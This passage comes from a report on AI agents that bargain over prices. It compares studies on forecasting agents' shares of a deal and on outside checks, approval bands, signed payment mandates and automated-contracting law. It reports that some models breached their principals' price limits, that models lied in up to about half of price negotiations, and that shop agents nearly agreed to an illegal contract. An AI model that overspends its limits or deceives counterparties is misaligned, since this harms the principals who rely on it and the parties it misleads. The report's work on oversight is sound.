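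In the Yale tournament, for instance, Gemini-2.5-Pro kept 36.6% as a buyer in self-play and GPT-4.1 kept 38.9%. When they traded with each other, Gemini-2.5-Pro kept 49.9% as the buyer and GPT-4.1 kept 23.4% as the buyer. On the bicycle, Gemini-2.5-Pro would have paid $80.04 and GPT-4.1 $90.64. A designer who saw only the self-play figures might expect an even match.

A single skill score for each model has a related weakness. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to rank 13 models in negotiations based on business-school cases. Its statistical model sets the expected difference between the two agents' shares at tanh(x/2), where x is the difference in skill plus adjustments for role and for who speaks first. With no other advantage, a skill gap of 0.5 gives a split of about 62% to 38%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73% to 27%. Because the curve flattens, the predicted share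 can't exceed 100%, whereas the simple role-score formula could predict a share above that.

In the Yale tournament, the buyer's share of the surplus in self-play ranged from 29.8% to 48.5%. A single skill score per model can't explain differences between models in self-play, because the scores cancel out when a model meets a copy of itself, leaving only role and speaking order to affect the predicted split. The role-score formula's forecasts explain about 87% of the variation among the 25 averages with one score per model, and more than 98% with separate scores for buying and selling.

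The Connecticut study allows a harder test, because its self-play negotiations were separate from those between models of different companies. The six cross-company averages reported by Liang and Xu give two forecasts of how Qwen3-Max would do against itself:

- Qwen3-Max kept 59.1% when it bought from GPT-5.2, and Gemini-3-Pro kept 54.3%. Gemini-3-Pro kept 79.0% when it bought from Qwen3-Max. The forecast is 59.1 + 79.0 − 54.3 = 83.8%.
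- With the other two models in swapped roles, it is 61.2 + 66.4 − 43.0 = 84.6%.

The next table compares the average of the two forecasts for each model with what happened. This is again a new calculation, and it uses none of the self-play results.

| Model | Forecast buyer's share in self-play | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 84.2% | 91.4% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% | 37.9% | 3.4 points |
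| Gemini-3-Pro | 56.0% | 53.9% | 2.1 points |

The average error is about 4 points, compared with 20 if the forecast for all three models had been the cross-company average of 60.5%. Chance could explain much of the error for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, but the error for Qwen3-Max is probably too large for that. Qwen3-Max's buyer did even better against its own seller than expected from the other results.

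The method did worse on two models from the same company. GPT-5-mini kept 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 kept 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini kept 41.9% in self-play. These results give a forecast of 45.6% for GPT-5.2 in self-play, which was nearly 8 points too high. The buyer and seller effects did not add up because GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5-mini as a buyer depended on the seller. It was about 10 points when they bought from GPT-5-mini, but less than 3 points when they bought from GPT-5.2.

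### From an average to a single deal

Even an accurate forecast of a pairing's average predicts a single deal poorly. Suppose the forecast of the average has a typical error of 2.6 points, the root-mean-square error in the Yale test that left out the pairing's own result. Suppose also that single deals have a standard deviation of 17 points around the true average, the highest figure consistent with the Connecticut cross-company results once patience is fixed. If the deals are independent, the typical error in predicting a batch's average falls with batch size as follows.

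| Deals in the batch | Typical error, in points | Error in the average bicycle price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | $6.88 |
| 10 | 6.0 | $2.39 |
| 100 | 3.1 | $1.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | $1.06 |

Knowing the pairing's average perfectly would reduce the forecast error for a single bicycle by only 8 cents, from $6.88 to $6.80. For a thousand bicycles, nearly all of the error comes from not knowing the average exactly. This uncertainty and the variation between individual deals contribute equally to the error at about 43 deals, so further testing of the pairing helps a large buyer much more than someone selling one bicycle.

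The 17 points include more than chance variation. The repeated runs in the house-sale experiment give a cleaner estimate of the variation due to chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 10 to 15 points if prices were normally distributed. That is $4 to $6 on the bicycle, and no information available before the talks could remove it. However, two of the four models closed at exactly the bottom of the range so often that a normal distribution fits their prices poorly.

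### Why the studies disagree about instructions

The experiments seem to disagree about how much instructions matter, but the researchers changed quite different things, which can affect a price in different ways. Liang and Xu say one instruction, the discount factor, affects the split most. Written instructions explained 1% to 3% of the variation in single results in the MIT competition, but 63% in the car sale run by Imas and colleagues. In Anthropic's office market, aggressive instructions had no clear benefit.

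A discount factor is part of the agent's payoff formula, so an agent that follows its instructions has a definite reason to accept a smaller share when its own factor falls.

An agent can put a named price straight into an offer, as the buyers may have done with their $225,000 target in the house-sale experiment. The higher asking prices that aggressive sellers named in the office market may have worked the same way.

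A full strategy can contain both kinds of number, along with rules for when to concede and when to leave. The writers in the car sale could name prices that suited their one car, but the MIT entrants wrote all-purpose texts, in which a fixed price would often have been useless or harmful.

Telling an agent to be warm or firm doesn't give it a number to offer, and the model may turn the same adjective into quite different offers from one conversation to the next. Tone had a larger effect on whether the two sides agreed than on the terms. Friendly messages can keep the talks going without settling who gets what.

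An input also explains more of the variation when researchers test more extreme values of it, even if the agents respond to it in the same way. The four patience settings in Liang and Xu's Connecticut study together explain about 10% of the variation in the buyer's share, with loss-making deals included. If they had tested only the two settings in which the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 or 0.7 and the seller's was 0.9, patience would have explained almost none of the variation. With only the two most extreme settings, it would have explained about 17%.

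The table compares several inputs by the largest difference in average share between any two values tested, the difference in deal rate, and the fraction of the variation among individual deals that each input explains.

| Input | Share of the range | Deal rate | R² for single deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, nine in self-play (Connecticut) | 54 points | 3 points between tiers | About 20% |
| Prompted patience (Connecticut) | 31 points | 1 point | About 10% |
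| Warmth from 0 to 100 (MIT, used table) | −12 points | About +40 points | 1% or less |
| Dominance from 0 to 100 (MIT, used chair) | +10 points | No clear effect | 1% or less |

Warmth matters little for predicting prices but a great deal for predicting whether agents reach a deal. The reverse is true of patience. In the Connecticut results, patience made up nearly all of the explained variance in the buyer's share of the surplus but only 7% of the explained variance in efficiency, the fraction of the possible total gain that the two sides achieved. The model's capability tier made up 66% of the latter. But all four inputs together explained only about 7% of the total variation in efficiency, so the tier was a weak guide to any one contract.

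The extremes can also exaggerate how much a typical choice matters. In the MIT chair negotiation, the best and worst agents' average gains differed by almost half the range, but one agent had instructions to negotiate as badly as possible. The standard deviation was just under 6% of the range for the MIT agents' averages and about 9% for the five Yale models' averages, both calculated by averaging the two roles and counting failed talks as zero. By this measure, switching from one typical model to another changed the result about 1.5 times as much as switching strategies did. But the comparison covers only five models, and all the MIT agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which may follow a complicated strategy less well than a newer model would.

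### Carrying a forecast to a new setting

Each of these forecasts was made and tested within a single experiment. A few models took part in several experiments, so their results can be compared to see how well they carry over. Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 29.8% as a buyer in self-play in the Yale tournament and 44.3% in the Connecticut study. The difference is worth $5.80 on the bicycle, seven times the average error of the role-score forecasts.

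GPT-4o-mini varied even more. In the Connecticut supply contracts, its buyers got less than half of the surplus when the agents could write messages and more than half when they could exchange only numbers. In the house sale, its buyers typically took the whole range. A designer who had tested the model in one of these settings could not have predicted whether the buyer or the seller would do better in another.

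**New versions.** In the Connecticut study, each company's baseline model is from an earlier generation than its mid-tier model, so we can use the older model's self-play result to forecast the newer one's. The error is 2 points from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, 7 points from Gemini-2.5-Flash to Gemini-3-Flash, and 14 points from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-32B. The average error is about 8 points, hardly better than the 9-point error from forecasting the nine-model average every time.

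Breach rates changed even more between generations, falling from 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini to zero for GPT-5-mini, and from 20.0% to 1.7% for Alibaba's models. Liang and Xu expect broad patterns, such as large differences between companies and more loss-making contracts from weaker models, to hold in similar settings. They say the exact shares, breach rates and rankings need to be measured again whenever a company updates its models.

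**Other rules and markets.** *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) tested five models on 111 tasks, from one buyer facing one seller to markets with several of each. The agents had to name a price in every message, and they reached a deal only when both named the same price. On a score that rewards quick deals as well as good terms, GPT-5.2 got 81.1 as a seller and 58.5 as a buyer, and Gemini-3-Flash got 73.3 and 61.1. In the Connecticut study, GPT-5.2 also favoured sellers more than Gemini-3-Flash did. But Gemini-3-Flash split the surplus almost evenly in that study, while in *AgenticPay* its sellers did clearly better than its buyers.

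In Liu and colleagues' tests, all five models scored lower as buyers when there were several sellers than when there was only one. A designer relying on ordinary economics would have expected higher scores, because a buyer with more sellers to choose from should get better terms. The drop was only 0.6 points for GPT-5.2, but it was 11.7 for Qwen3-14B, which fell from 47.4 to 35.7. Slower or failed talks also lower the score, so they may account for part of the drop.

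The software around a model can also change its results. Zhu, Cui and colleagues added steps in which the agent tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. They measured the total gain that two copies of a model achieved in a job negotiation with six terms, on a scale where 1 is roughly the maximum. The extra steps raised Grok-3's score from 0.854 to 0.962 and GPT-5.2's from 0.924 to 0.941, which put Grok-3 ahead. GPT-5 gained only 0.010 because it already scored 0.960 without them.

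In the same study, models' honesty depended on the kind of negotiation. o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in negotiations over several terms and 46.8% in negotiations over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 23.3% and 50.4%. A forecaster who had learned to trust a model's statements in one kind of negotiation could easily be misled in the other.

**Other goods.** Results carried over fairly well between items in the same catalogue. Bergemann and colleagues split each pairing's results into five groups by the buyer's maximum. Forecasting each group from the other four gives an average error of about 4.4 points, or $1.75 on the bicycle. Some of that error is chance, because each group had only 80 listings. The largest error was for Gemini-2.5-Flash buying from DeepSeek-V3. Flash kept 19% in the lowest group, compared with a forecast of about 41% from the four higher groups.

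**Unknown opponents.** A firm that puts its agent on an open market often won't know which model it will meet. If the seller is equally likely to be any of the five Yale models, the pairing's average has a standard deviation of about 10 points for a designer who knows only the buyer's model, compared with about 13 points for one who knows neither. On the bicycle, knowing the buyer's model reduces this part of the uncertainty from $5.30 to about $4.20. Knowing the seller's model instead reduces it to $3.40, because the buyer's model mattered less.

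The opponent may also be a person. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had GPT-5 buy a property from business-school students, and it took 60% of the range on average. A later assignment in the same course had students negotiate a job offer with seven terms against GPT-5. The students took about 54% of the total gain, which is not clearly different from an even split. The course had just coached them on that type of negotiation, so the change may come from the coaching, the extra terms or both.

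## Controlling agreements whose exact terms cannot be forecast

A firm that can't predict what its agent will pay for a bicycle can still make sure the agent never pays more than $100. Software can check each offer against the limit before it goes out, so this requires no forecast. Steering the average price of a thousand bicycles requires forecasting only the average, which trial runs make possible. Fixing the price of one particular bicycle in advance would take a much better forecast than the inputs in these experiments allow, so a principal who must know that price beforehand shouldn't let agents negotiate it.

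### Checking offers outside the model

Several models breached their limits even when the instructions repeated those limits. An ordinary program outside the model, placed between the agent and the other side, can block any offer beyond the limit. This works however reliably the model follows its instructions, provided that every binding offer and acceptance passes through the program.

The designer therefore has to separate binding offers from chat, as the Yale researchers did. If another language model has to judge from ordinary prose whether the agents have agreed, as in the shopping experiment, the check fails whenever that judgment is wrong. The check must also cover the agent's own offers. If it covers only acceptances, the agent can bid $105, which is over its limit, and the seller can close the deal by accepting.

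*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a program that checks each offer and acceptance in the AgenticPay tests. Each must contain a price that the program can read, no higher than the buyer's cap and no lower than the seller's floor. If a proposal fails, a fixed rule produces a replacement, which the program also checks. The program can apply a cap only if it has one, so a $1,000 bicycle passes if nobody entered a cap. It also passes if someone typed the cap as $1,000 instead of $100. Even with the correct $100 cap, a price of $95 plus $15 for delivery passes unless the program checks the total.

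A designer should count breaches separately from profits, because the scoring in those tests can reward a seller for a sale that breaches the buyer's limit. A seller's score is the sale price minus the seller's minimum, minus 0.1 for each round. Selling the bicycle for $110 after five rounds would earn the seller 49.5 points, more than any sale within both agents' limits, even though the buyer's agent would have overspent.

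In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o set prices and advertising budgets for a simulated shop. Without an outside check, they broke the rules in 82.7% of adversarial scenarios. With the check, the same model broke none. A program also searched 174 million possible states of the shop and found none that broke a rule. A current model would probably break fewer rules without the check, but the guarantee holds regardless of the model. It covers only the rules the researchers had written, because the search tested no others.

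That check repaired some bad proposals by moving them to the nearest permitted value, so a 60% price increase became 50%. This would work poorly in bargaining. If the buyer's agent bids $105 and the program changes the bid to the $100 limit, the seller is offered the most the buyer can pay. Blocking the bid and returning to the agent's last permitted offer would be safer. The shop also had to price everything at least 10% above cost. Under the same rule, a seller whose bicycle cost $60 would refuse anything below $66 and lose every possible sale between those prices.

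For a contract with several numbers, the program has to calculate the profit. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards that purchasing firms normally use, such as approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, so their breach rates are for models without those safeguards. A few lines of code could have blocked the loss-making contracts in their study. But a real buyer has to estimate demand, and if the estimate is too high, the program will approve a contract that loses money.

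### Bad deals at acceptable prices

A price check that passes a $70 bicycle may also pass a $99.99 one, and it doesn't detect harmful terms other than price. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), AI agents ran a small shop in the company's office. An employee asked to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper agent and its manager, also an AI agent, were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. The deal was worth only $260, so a spending limit would probably not have stopped it.

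Concessions can also move from the price to another term. After the manager arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Similarly, a bicycle seller's agent could keep to its $60 minimum but offer free delivery that costs the seller $20.

A designer can prevent agents from agreeing to unexpected terms by limiting binding offers to a form with a few fixed fields and sending any other term to a person. This gives up some useful trades, such as a seller servicing a bicycle before the sale for a buyer who values the service at more than it costs.

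Some harms can't be detected by checking each deal separately. If sellers' agents all drifted towards the same high asking price, every sale could still pass both sides' checks. Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach anyone with authority to correct it.

### Trial runs against likely opponents

In a trial run, the designer has the agent bargain many times with a test opponent, using the exact model version, instructions and software that the firm will use. The results give an average price, the spread of prices, a deal rate and a breach rate. The breach rate takes the most runs to measure. Even after 300 runs without a breach, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%.

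Some test opponents follow fixed rules, as in TERMS-Bench, where a language model only writes the opponent's messages. The designer can then change one thing about the agent without changing the opponent's strategy. But such an opponent may not expose the agent's worst failures. GPT-4.1's breaches as a seller in the Yale tournament all came against o3, so the trials should also include the strongest models that the agent might meet. If there are too many pairings to test, the role-score forecast can estimate average prices for the untested ones, but not breach rates.

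Designers can also use trial runs to find which changes improve the average terms. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that in Anthropic's book market, instructions to be ruthless improved an agent's result by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading the agent from Haiku to Opus improved the result about six times as much. A firm in a similar market that wants better average terms should therefore test another model before devoting weeks to rewriting the prompt.

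Real opponents may still do things that no trial included. Anthropic warns that simulations have limits. In dealings with its shop agents, employees tried to buy gold bars below market value, and one claimed, without evidence, to be voting for a whole department.

### An approval band for the bicycle

Suppose a firm plans to buy 1,000 bicycles like the one in the earlier examples, with limits of $60 and $100. In trial runs against the model that most sellers use, prices are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of $80 and a standard deviation of $6. The firm lets its agent complete any purchase between $70 and $90 and sends the rest to a person.

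About 96 purchases would fall outside this band, half above it and half below. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take eight hours. The cheap ones are worth checking because the bicycle may be broken or the seller's agent may have made a mistake. The expensive ones average about $92.50, which still leaves the firm $7.50 better off than with no bicycle. Rejecting all the expensive ones would lose the firm about $360, unless it could buy cheaper bicycles elsewhere.

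Prices can change when the sellers switch to another model. In the Yale tournament, replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the seller raised the average price of the bicycle by nearly $8 when o3 was the buyer. The table shows how the band would perform after several possible changes.

| Average price | Standard deviation | Purchases outside the band, per 1,000 | Average price of those inside |
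|---|---|---|---|
| $80 (as in the trials) | $6 | 96 | $80.00 |
| $82 | $6 | 114 | $81.25 |
| $88 | $6 | 371 | $84.44 |
| $88 | $1 | 23 | $87.94 |

If the average price were $88 and the spread unchanged, the reviewer would notice. The price check would block about 23 of the 371 purchases for exceeding $100, and the other 348 would take 29 hours to review. The remaining 629 would go through automatically for an average of $4.44 more than before.

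The last row is worse for the firm. The new model always ends up close to $88, so nearly every purchase falls inside the band. The firm pays about $8 more per bicycle, but the reviewer gets fewer cases than before, so the change could look like an improvement.

The firm can catch this by tracking the average price of each batch of 25 purchases. With a standard deviation of $6, that average has a standard error of $1.20, so it would rarely fall outside $76.40 to $83.60 by chance. A rise to $88 would almost certainly show up in the first batch. A rise to $82 would take about 11 batches, or 275 purchases, to detect, and by then the firm would have overpaid by $550.

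These figures are based on a starting average of exactly $80. An estimate from 50 trial runs would have a standard error of about 85 cents, large enough to cause false alarms or hide a small change. With 400 runs, the standard error would be 30 cents. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, since bicycles may simply have become more expensive. The firm would have to repeat the trials with the models that sellers are now likely to use and set a new band.

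### What human approval costs

Two agents can finish bargaining in seconds, but a reviewer may be asleep or in a meeting. Unless the seller has agreed to hold the offer, the item may be gone before the reviewer answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude's work sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. People can hardly review everything either. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Widening the band of prices that an agent can accept without review saves reviewers' time but lets more overpriced deals through.

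Having another AI agent handle the approvals is faster, but it may not be much of a check. The manager in Anthropic's shop denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. Fixed procedures worked better. Once the shopkeeper had to research an item before quoting a price and delivery time, its quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer delivery estimates.

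### Posted prices and formulas

If a seller posts a price of $80 and the buyer can only accept or decline, both know the terms in advance, but some worthwhile deals fail. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the lowest price the seller will accept and the highest price the buyer will pay are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A fixed price of $50 then produces a sale in a quarter of cases and achieves 75% of the possible gains. The best voluntary bargaining procedure achieves about 84% if both sides are perfectly rational, so fixing the price in advance gives up about nine percentage points. With real agents the loss could be smaller, or the fixed price could even do better, because they also waste gains when talks fail.

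Another option is to keep the negotiation but let a formula choose one side's offers. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tested this for a freight broker, which negotiates shipping prices with carriers. The formula set every price, and a language model only translated between numbers and messages. The formula performed about as well as a language model with 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The formula never retracted an offer, while that model did so an average of 2.64 times per negotiation. However, the researchers deliberately did not tell the model to avoid retractions, so part of that difference comes from the prompt.

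The formula gives the same offer whenever its inputs are the same, and the firm can change language models without changing its pricing. The pricing component never reads the carrier's messages, so manipulative text can't reach it directly. The formula makes the firm's own behaviour predictable, but the final price still depends on the carrier's replies, and a carrier that works out the formula could exploit it.

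Auctions also replace haggling with fixed rules, and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider them as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents. Agents still have reasons to bid strategically under these rules, as the lost trades in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions showed. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, similarly concludes that in trading systems from floor trading to AI agents, each new technology changes the cost of the old impossibility results but doesn't remove them.

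### Signed purchase mandates

AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents, requires outside checks on purchases. Under version 0.2 of the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, an agent needs two signed documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy the specific items, and the payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them.

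A user who is present sees and approves the final purchase, while one who is away signs a set of constraints beforehand, such as one used bicycle for at most $100. The agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies must use deterministic code to compare that purchase with the constraints, even if they use language models elsewhere. Whatever price had been forecast, a used bicycle at $105 would fail this check and one at $99 would pass.

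The agent must also wait for a rejection before it presents another purchase under the same constraints. This rule is meant to stop it from buying several bicycles with one authorization. The screen where the user signs can't run on a language model, but the shopping agent drafts the text, so a user who signs without reading it may approve the wrong limit.

Mandates protect only the buyer. They don't contain the seller's $60 minimum, so a seller that uses an agent needs its own check before its software signs a sale. The specification also doesn't define how one shopping agent could pass its authority to another.

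A related standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), separates the binding terms from the agents' conversation. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the signed checkout mandate to contain the full terms the merchant has already signed. If the agents mentioned $75 in conversation but the signed terms specify $85, the signatures cover only the $85 price. AP2 allows the parties to use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't specify how to resolve one.

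### Reported work on negotiation norms

A mandate limits what an agent may buy but doesn't specify how it should treat the other side. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic is working on norms for negotiations between models. According to 凤凰网's summary, the company is weighing how often an agent should consult its user, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming too suspicious. These are partly forecasting problems, since an agent that consults its user only about surprising offers needs some idea of which offers are normal.

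Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. The report relies on unnamed sources, and neither summary mentions a published draft, so it is unclear whether the document would set limits that software can enforce, as AP2's mandates do, or only give the model instructions.

The researchers behind the book market also drew on the rules for human representatives, according to Colliander. US stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A price check doesn't test that understanding, so it would not have stopped the office-market agent from buying its principal a second copy of a snowboard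 he already owned.

### When an agent does something unexpected

If a bad deal gets past every check, the principal may want to cancel it. The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), addresses this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. In the resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote, the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider the Model Law favourably. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it.

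Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an agent's actions to the person who uses the agent for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this attribution. UNCITRAL's guide to the law treats automated systems as tools without a will, and starts from the principle that those who use them in trade bear the risk of what they produce.

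Article 8 makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an agent's action if two conditions hold:

- The agent's user "could not reasonably have expected the action".
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the seller's agent has been asking $80 for the bicycle and then sends a binding offer of $8. The seller could hardly have expected this, and a buyer who had seen the earlier price should have realized that something was wrong. The seller would have a good case for refusing the sale. If the agent instead sells for $55, it has breached the seller's $60 minimum, but the buyer doesn't know about the minimum and sees only a good price, so the sale would probably stand. Principals could therefore seldom use Article 8 to get out of a deal when their agent breaches a limit in an ordinary way.

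Trial runs could even weaken the principal's case, because the test is what the user could reasonably have expected, and the guide lists information about the system's design and operation among the relevant factors. A seller whose trials showed occasional sales at $55 would find it hard to argue that such a sale was unforeseeable. Skipping the trials wouldn't necessarily help, because a seller who didn't foresee the sale might still reasonably have been able to expect it.

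Countries can also enact the law without Article 8, because some drafters thought a separate rule unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with existing contract law. Existing rules on mistake would still apply.

The parties can also settle these questions before the agents start. They might agree, for instance, that only offers sent through a particular command count as theirs, or that either side may cancel a sale within an hour if the price falls outside an agreed range. The guide cites trading platforms whose rules allow erroneous transactions to be reversed, and Article 8 leaves such agreements in force.
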